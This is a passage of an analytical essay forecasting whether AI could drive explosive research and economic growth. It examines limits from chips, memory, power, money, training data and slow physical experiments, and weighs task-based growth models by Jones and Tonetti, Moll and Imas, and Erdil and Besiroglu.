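The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold (0.92 log points) a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of that year. If they started from 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, they could only grow as fast as total supply. In the running example, software growth would drop from 2.8 log points a year to 1.8.

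The total supply of computing grows when companies spend more and when each dollar buys more computing. The largest cloud companies raise their capital spending by about 70% a year (0.53 log points). Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar has improved by about 30% a year (0.26) over the long run and 49% a year (0.40) since 2023. Together, these rates imply that supply grows 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year, close to the measured growth.

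If spending stopped growing, computing power would eventually grow only as fast as chips improve, so flat spending implies a gK of roughly 0.3. Growth would take several years to slow to that rate, because even a constant budget adds a lot to a recently built stock of chips. After last year's 2.6-fold growth, flat spending on chips that improve 30% a year would still increase computing power 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.4-fold in the fourth, if no chips wore out.

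### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs logic circuits, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could therefore get more logic by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, but they had few other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory, so they had to wait for new factories.

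TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, is quickly expanding its packaging capacity. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month, with waits of at least seven to nine months for equipment. Expanding logic production takes longer, since a new chip factory needs two to three years, according to TSMC's chief executive as quoted by the podcast SuperDataScience. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's most advanced logic was already in short supply by September 2026, and Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

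The memory maker SK Hynix expects shortages until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). It has already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Evertiq, 2026, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*). The agreements are better evidence than the forecast, since a memory company gains when customers fear a shortage. Some investors worry about oversupply instead, and a rally in memory shares stalled as they reconsidered that risk (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

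Further ahead, the scarce input may be the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, puts output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030, which is growth of only 9% a year. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of AI chips, the roughly 700 machines in place by 2030 could support at most 200 gigawatts. AI now draws tens of gigawatts, so this limit leaves room for several more years of growth. The figures are second-hand, and better chip designs would get more computing out of each machine.

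### Electricity, buildings and money

Builders can now take a large data centre from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site it tracks had about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 and that the largest planned site should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. At that pace, the record would double in 16 months rather than ten, unless a company announces a larger site.

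Land for data centers is easy to find. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the valuable inputs as a large power connection, completed grid work, permits, equipment and a construction team ready to start. Anthropic spread one project over five sites partly to use connections that different developers already held. Waiting times for a new connection vary by site, so a national average would be a poor guide to the wait for a particular project.

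Estimates of the total power supply vary widely. Patel expects the United States to add 20 gigawatts a year without much trouble, according to ccm-design-engineer's *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*. A Stanford course page puts growth in power for AI at just 15% a year and limits the growth of computing supply to that of its slowest-growing input. But the computing that chips do per unit of electricity also improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so even 15% more power would allow 1.6 times as much computing each year. This gives a gK of 0.48 and, in the running example, software growth of about 1 log point a year.

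Money looks plentiful for now. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing it. Investors lent $4.5 billion of this without a supplier's guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt. Industry executives are less confident. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck, citing costs of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a possible total of about $7 trillion by 2030.

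Both views can be right about different years. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it grew 70% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030 and $20 trillion in 2032, around a fifth of current world output. Spending can't keep growing at that pace for ten years unless AI makes the economy much larger.

| Limit | Current growth | Time to expand | Estimates from | Likely to bind |
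|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 | 7–9 months or more for equipment | Chen | within two years |
| Memory | over half of SK Hynix's 2027–28 capacity taken | years | Evertiq, Ganglani | within two years, perhaps until 2030 |
| Advanced logic | short at TSMC in 2026 | 2–3 years | Chen, SuperDataScience | within two years |
| Powered sites | record size doubles every 10 months | under 2 years, plus any wait for the grid | Epoch AI | within two years in some places |
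| Lithography machines | about 9% a year | most of a decade | 2ooks | from about 2030 |
| Money | 70% a year | months | Epoch AI | within ten years |

The last column is a judgement based on the lead times. Factories that aren't already under construction will add almost no chips before 2029, at any price. Over ten years, companies can build as many packaging lines and memory plants as they can afford, so the binding limits become the budget and the inputs that expand slowly regardless of spending.

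### Research that has to wait for the physical world

Outside AI, many fields depend on experiments that computers can't speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will accelerate mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

If a fixed share s of a project's time goes to work that AI can't speed up, unlimited AI labour can make the project at most 1/s times as fast. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. Removing the other four years makes development only 1.7 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would also require shortening the trials to one year.

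A fixed waiting time limits how quickly one round of trials can build on the last, as with experiments on AI, but it doesn't cap the number of new drugs per year. With enough patients and money, a hundred candidates can go through six-year trials as quickly as ten. In the idea production function, the wait therefore acts as a delay between effort and progress.

Evidence on how much AI shortens physical research mostly concerns single steps, such as AlphaFold's prediction of protein shapes. Automated laboratories can run 168 hours a week instead of 40, up to 4.2 times as long, but a cell culture that takes a week to grow still takes a week, and a field test of a crop still takes a growing season. AI can help by predicting results well enough that researchers can skip some tests, or by finding an early sign that a treatment works, if regulators accept that sign.

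Some of the waiting is administrative. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice. Governments could shorten such delays without new science, so forecasters shouldn't treat the full length of past trials as fixed.

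### Factories that build factories

The limits on chips and power would loosen if machines could build more machines without human workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow. It uses American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then finds the mix of industries that expands fastest when they reinvest all their output.

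Assuming no new technology, physical output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Growth today is much slower because people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and there are no workers to staff extra factories. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months, and one that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years.

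For AI research, even this expansion would mostly preserve the current pace. A yearly doubling contributes 0.69 log points to gK, and chips that improve 30% a year bring it to 0.95, almost exactly today's growth in supply. With a two-year doubling, gK is 0.61 and software growth settles at about 1.2. Computing could grow faster for a while if it took a larger share of output, or if AI also sped up chip design. The expansion's larger effect is that spending would no longer have to level off at some share of a slowly growing economy.

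The start would be slow by comparison. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Denain and Rivière (2026) examine the early years in more detail in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Factories take 6–12 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The world's output of precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

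Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million would be plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even the higher figure would replace few of them at first. Wartime industry also expanded quickly, but not immediately. American fighter plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, while synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière's estimates leave out robots that build robots, so they are useful for checking the first few years of Binder's projection but much less so for the doublings after that.

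Binder's tables may also be too coarse. They measure purchases in dollars, so they imply that doubling spending on chipmaking equipment doubles the amount of equipment. That seems unlikely, at least this decade, given ASML's production plans. A shortage of ASML's machines could hold back chip production even if steel and concrete output doubled on schedule.

Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, moving every worker to that task would allow production to grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is the ceiling for a σ of 0, the most pessimistic case, but it assumes every worker can learn the remaining task. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots by about 2030 and thinks energy will then limit growth more than labour will.

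Regulation could delay all of this. Binder argues that a ban would have to hold in every country, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also doubt that such coordination would last, and they find that investment delays of a few years only slightly reduce the growth their model predicts. But they are considering growth of 30% a year, and a delay reduces faster growth by a larger proportion. In the formula above, a one-year delay cuts a growth rate of 0.3 log points by about a fifth, and Binder's 0.69 by more than a third.

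## Allowing for limits on data

Companies can build more chips and power stations, but people write new text slowly. AI systems need training data before they can do research, so a shortage could hold back progress even with unlimited chips. Cunningham and colleagues place data between software and capability in their model. If data runs short, each software improvement adds less capability, and the feedback from capability to research weakens.

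### The floor that a fixed stock of data sets

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens of training text. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 is error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

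If D is fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the last term stays at 0.036, so the error can't fall below 1.726 however large the model is. The table starts from the best model size for this amount of text and shows how much error remains above 1.69.

| Computing power for training | Text fixed at 300 trillion tokens | Text growing with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| 10 times as much | 0.050 | 0.046 |
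| 100 times as much | 0.043 | 0.033 |
| Unlimited | 0.036 | 0 |

A developer with plenty of text would reach 0.036 with about 50 times the starting computing power. A developer with a fixed amount of text would not get more than 0.036, however much computing power it used.

The formula was fitted to models far smaller than today's, so applying it to 300 trillion tokens is a long extrapolation. It also doesn't show how much a given reduction in error adds to a model's ability to do research.

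### How much text exists

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) made the first detailed projection. The researchers estimated that books, scientific papers, filtered web pages and similar sources held about 9 trillion words of high-quality text. Training datasets were growing more than 50% a year, while the supply of such text was growing only 4–5%, so the researchers expected developers to run out before 2026.

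In a revision under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised their estimate of the usable stock to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful as books and papers, which multiplied the estimate by five. Models could also be trained on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied it by another two to five. They projected that the stock would be fully used between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

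A rough calculation gives the same median. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the stock. The best amount of training text grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so if the computing power used in training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, datasets roughly double each year. At that rate, they would grow 20-fold and match the stock in about four years.

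The date comes sooner if developers train small models on extra text to reduce the compute needed to run them. Using five times the scaling law's optimal number of tokens per parameter brings the median date forward to 2027.

Finding more text delays the data limit only briefly while datasets keep doubling. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social media platforms could expand the raw stock to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but this would postpone the limit by only a year and a half. Using private messages would also violate their senders' privacy. Paying people to write isn't practical at this scale either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

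### What happened as the limit came near

Some sources of new human text have shrunk. According to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), monthly questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell from over 200,000 to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, as programmers asked AI instead. The shortage is also uneven across languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content and that the government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

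Toohey (2026) reports in *AI companies are buying up old books* that the companies have started buying printed books from before 2022, which are free of AI-generated text, in batches of 1,000 to a million. At about 100,000 tokens a book, a million books would add only 0.03% to the stock of text, so the purchases make sense only for improving data quality.

AI progress didn't stall, partly because developers found other ways to improve models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from further training after the model had learned from general text.

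### Repeating text and generating more

Training on the same text several times is the simplest way to get more from it, but the 300 trillion tokens already include this gain, so a forecaster shouldn't add it again. Other methods may extract more from the same text. Fang et al. (2026), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, let models look up passages from their training data while answering questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this raised scores about as much as using five times the computing power for the original training, so that training had evidently not extracted everything useful from the text.

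AI can also write plenty of new training text. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing, though mixing in human text reduces this problem.

Rewriting existing text has worked better. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites BeyondWeb, which made training 7.7 times as fast by systematically rephrasing web documents. In the FineWeb-Edu project, filtering alone made each token about eight times as useful. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, puts the reported gains from selecting, filtering and generating data at six- to ninefold.

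These results show that models can learn the same material faster, but not that generated text can push the best models past the floor. Training on a larger model's output, for example, works only once someone has built that model. To surpass that model by training on its output, developers need a way to tell which outputs are better than usual.

### Why checkable answers keep supplying a signal

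In mathematics and programming, a program can check a model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training uses these checks to make the successful approaches more likely. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and more computing power allows more attempts. The developer can then train the model on a solution it could rarely find before, without any new human text.

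No program can check exactly whether an essay or a choice of research direction is good, so a person or another AI has to judge it. People are slow and expensive, and an AI judge makes mistakes that training can amplify. Suppose 1% of attempts are good, and the judge accepts all of those and 5% of the bad ones. Only about one in six accepted attempts is then good, whereas all of them would be with an exact checker.

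Checkable tasks have limits too. A model that never succeeds at a task gets no useful signal from it, so developers need problems of suitable difficulty. Long tasks yield less information per unit of computing power, because hours of work may end in a single pass or fail. Someone also has to build the tasks, which can mean copying whole websites for AI agents to practise on.

Evidence from 2026 on the gap between checkable and open-ended work is limited and mixed. In the tests of research judgement described earlier, AI did worse than people at some open-ended tasks and better at others.

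Cunningham and colleagues model what would happen if the gap persisted. They separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Software could then accelerate while a lack of data kept broad capabilities from doing the same. In the running example with an r of 1.2, this would happen if each doubling of software efficiency reduced its percentage effect on broad capabilities by more than 11%.

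### Data as a by-product of work

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a whole economy in which doing a task generates the data machines need to learn it. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the data accumulated on that task and η is between 0 and 1. For each task, companies use people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1/η, demand for the tasks with little data stays high enough for data on them to accumulate, and machines eventually take over every task. If σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well machines learn from data, companies concentrate their machines on the tasks with the most data. Those tasks then generate even more data, and people keep doing the rest.

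Even complete automation takes a long time. After an initial fast phase, the share of tasks left to people falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is the time since the start. With an η of 0.2, the value Farboodi and colleagues use in their illustrations, the share halves only when t has grown 16-fold. If people still did 10% of tasks after 10 years, they would do 5% after 160 years. With an η of 0.5, they would reach 5% after 20 years.

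According to the earlier result, an explosion can happen despite human bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks fast enough. Automation may be too slow for this if it has to wait for data from ordinary work.

The slow pace depends on a fixed stock of machines. When Farboodi and colleagues allow investment in more machines, growth becomes explosive despite diminishing returns to data. Automation also spreads further if data from one task helps with others, though a few data-rich sectors could still automate well before the rest of the economy. Their model leaves out deliberate data collection, such as hiring doctors and lawyers to write examples, which could speed up the early stages. It also lets productivity rise without limit as data accumulates, which is more optimistic than a scaling law in which some error remains however much data is added.

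### How much software progress is really better data

Measured gains in software efficiency include the effect of better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for much of the gain. For example, the Qwen3 models have almost the same design as the older Llama 2 but perform far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to more and better-targeted data. Millidge bases this argument on experience in the field rather than measurements.

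*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that separates the effect of better data from that of better model designs. It combined designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using these combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the total reduction.

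The split is less certain than it looks, partly because the two gains overlap. Changing both together gave about a 15-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. The combined improvement was only 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate. The experiment used so little computing power that it probably missed improvements that matter mainly in large models. Small models may also benefit more from careful filtering, because they have less room to absorb useless text.

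Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that both better data and the scale-dependent gains found by Gundlach and colleagues were important, but that the numbers don't fully fit this explanation. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on AI-generated data and still found very fast progress.

If data accounted for a large share of progress and came from outside the laboratory, the case for an explosion would be weaker. Suppose a third of the measured progress came from new examples that people were paid to write. AI researchers working with fixed inputs couldn't repeat that part, so it shouldn't count towards the returns to their research. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from laboratory growth would fall from 0.96 to 0.64, and their estimate from language-model papers from 1.89 to 1.26. The gains from better filtering could also run out, because most of the datasets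 in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages.

Data work that AI can do itself belongs in the feedback loop. Automated researchers could test thousands of ways to filter text or build new practice tasks. Epoch AI notes that such progress may depend less on larger training runs than progress in model design does. A forecast therefore needs to estimate how much of the better data required new human input.

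### Putting data into the forecast

A forecaster can count filtering, rewriting and building practice tasks as research, and treat newly written human text and expert examples as a separate input. The simplest version makes research effort proportional to

A^(1−w) × D^w

where D is now the supply of human data and w is its weight. If D is fixed, the effective returns are r × (1−w). The running example, with an r of 1.2 and no limit on computing power for experiments, becomes:

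| Weight of human data (w) | Effective r | Software after 3 years | After 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 120 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 42 | 2,300 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 18 | 134 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 9 | 27 |

A weight above one sixth prevents an explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues list the effect of data on capabilities among the quantities researchers still have to estimate, so a forecast should cover a range of weights.

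Software may also help models learn more from each token. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has this effect, in which case data may never become a bottleneck. If each 1% improvement in software increases the effective amount of data by e%, the effective returns are r × (1 − w + we). When w is 0.25, raising e from 0 to 0.5 increases the effective returns from 0.9 to 1.05. The formula assumes that software and data have a σ of 1. If σ is lower, scarce data eventually limits research effort, however small its weight is.

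The weight probably differs between kinds of research. It could be close to 0 for making code run faster, where a computer can measure the result, and much higher for choosing research directions. A forecast that uses a single weight could therefore predict the first burst of progress correctly but get its duration wrong.

A shift in spending would be one sign that data has become the limit. Villalobos and colleagues expected a shortage to reverse the usual pattern, in which laboratories spend far more on computing power than on data. In 2025, Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two large suppliers of training data, at around $1 billion each, still well below what laboratories spent on computing. It would also be a sign if larger models gained little when trained on the same text, or if progress slowed on open-ended work but continued on checkable tasks. Purchases of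 old books are weaker evidence, since a laboratory with plenty of data might still buy them as a cheap source of good writing.

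## Going from AI capability to economic growth

Computers have improved enormously without speeding up economic growth. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. Yet American income per person still grows about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, because prices dropped faster than use grew. AI could follow the same pattern if the rest of the economy doesn't keep up.

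### What infinite productivity would be worth

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, the new level of output, as a multiple of the old one, is

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula above follows from the bakery equation, in which each group of tasks adds a term to Y^ρ. In a competitive economy, a group's share of that sum equals its share of costs, s. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so infinite output from a group shrinks its term to zero. Y^ρ then falls to (1−s) times its old value, so output rises to (1−s)^(1/ρ) times its old value.

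| Share of costs | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of all labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP (half of labour's two-thirds share). If σ is 0.3, output would rise 19% (the paper prints 18%). In a later essay, Jones assumes that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and again gets 19%, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2026). The results match only because the essay's figure implies a lower σ, of about 0.2.

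The formula leaves out what people do after AI takes over their work. In the model of research tasks, the exponent was 1/(1−σ), which is one higher, because researchers moved to the tasks that AI couldn't do. If everyone in the cognitive third moved to the remaining tasks and was just as productive there, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be 78% instead of 19%. Over 15 years, that would add 3.9 percentage points to annual growth, compared with 1.2 points if nobody moved. The true figure is probably in between, since an accountant can't immediately work as an electrician.

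### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on American data since 1950. In their model, a firm uses either people or machines for each task and switches when machines become cheaper. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines keep getting better at the task while people barely improve. This gives

TFP growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share of income × machines' lead

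The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Estimating it takes three steps:

1. The productivity of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew 2.3% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023.
2. Machines took over an estimated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks adds 1.7/0.7, or 2.4%, a year to that productivity.
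3. That leaves about −0.1% for growth common to all tasks. TFP grew 1.2% a year, so machines must account for all of it. With capital earning 35% of income, their lead has to be about 3.6 points a year.

By the same method, American business would have had at least 87% less TFP growth since 1950 if it had automated no additional tasks.

### How reliable is the accounting?

The 1.7% is the weakest number. No official statistics record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each period. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this method the key "weak link" in their results.

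In their own check, halving the automation rate reduces the minimum lead of machines from 3.6 points to 0.1, and growth common to all tasks could then explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. In that case, the data would no longer show that automation drove growth.

The task lists also include only work that existed both in 1950 and today, so they leave out new tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat new technology as a better way of doing old tasks; for example, a GPS-guided tractor is a new way to till the soil.

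Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms first automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines. If firms mostly automated tasks that needed little labour, the calculation would overstate the machines' lead.

The evidence for a σ of 0.3 comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti consider these values upper limits on σ, because when machines get cheaper, firms can also use them for more tasks. This makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are.

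### Two simulated futures

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with a λ of 1 and a β of 3. In their model, new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, and higher output pays for more research. They run two simulations: one continues the pattern of American business since 1950, and the other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

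| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not without full automation | before 2060 |
| Strength of feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The last row shows how much extra income per person eventually results from each 1% of extra output, through new ideas and the automation they bring. If this value is above 1, growth can explode even with a constant population.

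In the first simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. A feedback of 0.95 is so close to 1 that growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but getting near that rate would take far longer than a century.

The explosion in the second simulation happens only if people's share of tasks falls to zero or approaches it. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume, based on introspection, that people improve at their work. In the first simulation, the same 3% makes no visible difference for 75 years, so disagreements about which jobs will always need people matter little for forecasts on that path.

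The 2060 date also depends on when the simulation begins. It starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the historical average. If the economy only began to behave like the computer industry in 2030, a similar path would lead to an explosion around 2070.

For a quick check, Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for the feedback:

feedback ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is people's own improvement and 3% is initial growth in total output. Other values of x and σ give:

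| Remaining tasks automated each year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the estimate) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1.7% (past patterns) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 1.83 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

With automation at the computer industry's pace, growth explodes in every column. At the historical pace, the result depends on σ.

### What changed between versions

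The figures of 2.5% by 2075 and an explosion around 2060 come from the March 2026 version of the paper. Jones and Tonetti released the newest version through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in November.

Jones and Tonetti have lowered their main value of σ over the year. In January they used 0.5, and growth rose to at least 5% a year in every scenario. The March version used 0.3, which put the historical case just below the threshold for an explosion. By July, according to Bayesian Investor, σ was 0.2. Neely's essay *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (2026), published the day after the NBER release, points to the same value. It reports that output falls 68% if tasks worth 1% of GDP become a tenth as productive. The model gives that result with a σ of 0.2, whereas 0.3 would give a 39% fall.

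A lower σ should slow growth, but other inputs evidently changed too. In May, Jones presented slightly faster growth for both futures than in the March version, and the computer-industry case now reaches 13% by 2040 instead of nearly 10%. The minimum lead of machines across industries fell from 5 points a year in January to 3 in March. These revisions are large enough that the dates are only approximate. The general pattern of a slow start followed by much faster growth has not changed.

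### A capabilities explosion without a growth explosion

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

They recommend thinking about the level of income first. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in 15 years grows 16.6% a year. If the faster rate lasted another 15 years, people would be 100 times as rich as today. Many people who find double-digit growth plausible might hesitate to predict a hundredfold rise in income.

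Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth, because replacing labour with capital removes the main bottleneck. But they argue that this requires five conditions to hold at the same time.

**Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.** For this to happen, AI has to reach hospitals, building sites and small firms as well as software companies. Jones points out that self-driving cars completed a desert race run by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and are still spreading more than 20 years later.

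**AI can keep raising growth substantially only if people keep spending heavily on what it produces.** Each product contributes to economic growth in proportion to its share of spending, and that share shrinks when the product becomes cheap. Suppose AI doubles the output of an industry with 10% of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between that industry's output and everything else (σ) is 0.3. Total output rises 3.6%, but the industry's share of spending drops to about 2%. A second doubling adds only 0.7%, and all later doublings together add 0.2%. Spending moves to things that AI can't easily supply, such as land, messy physical jobs and services that customers want from a person.

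**Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites Martin Ford's argument that workers are also customers, so replacing them removes demand for what the machines make. This is the least convincing of the five objections over the long run. The income that workers lose goes to the machines' owners, so demand falls short only if those owners neither spend nor invest it.

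**AI doesn't cause destructive cyberattacks.** When σ is low, damaging a small part of the economy lowers output far more than improving that part raises it. In the example Neely reports, a tenfold improvement in the same 1% of the economy would raise output by less than 1%.

**AI research makes technology in general advance explosively.** This depends on all the bottlenecks within research, including experiments, chips and data.

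If all five conditions are necessary, double-digit growth is less likely than the least likely condition. The conditions aren't independent, however, since AI capable enough to automate research would probably also spread faster. The last condition may not be necessary, because some models produce very fast growth without any technological progress.

Moll and Imas have bet that American income per person will grow less than 15% in every year through 2033. Winning would only partly support their claim, because the bet uses a higher threshold and a shorter period than the claim does.

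Anthropic's economic model has three scenarios. According to Moll and Imas, growth stays well within single digits in the "modest" and "substantial" scenarios and reaches double digits only in the "extreme" one. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, which would match only the extreme scenario. Some economists have links to AI companies. Jones, for example, has been a paid Anthropic employee, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June 2026, although he finished his essay before the company approached him.

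### Increasing returns once AI can replace labour

The best-developed case for explosive growth starts from the limits on human labour. A richer economy can buy more machines and fund more research, but it can't expand its workforce in the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to replace workers would remove this limit, because the economy could then use its output to increase every input, including labour.

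Let κ be the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that money can buy rise 1%. With r again for the returns to research, growth becomes hyperbolic when

κ + r > 1

Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy give an r of 0.32. While people do the work, κ is about a third, capital's share of income, so r + κ is 0.65. If AI replaced labour completely and nothing else were scarce, doubling all inputs would double output, so κ would be 1 and the sum 1.32. Even if land or other fixed resources lowered κ to 0.7, the sum would still exceed 1.

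This reasoning has some historical support. For most of the past, higher output fed a larger population, and more people produced more ideas, which raised output further. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Tom Davidson's argument that this loop made growth accelerate until about 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore the loop because higher output could again pay for more workers.

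Erdil and Besiroglu also find that growth can exceed 30% a year with no technological progress at all. In their model, the economy invests a share s of its output in machines and AI workers. It grows faster than 30% if an AI that does the work of an average American costs less than

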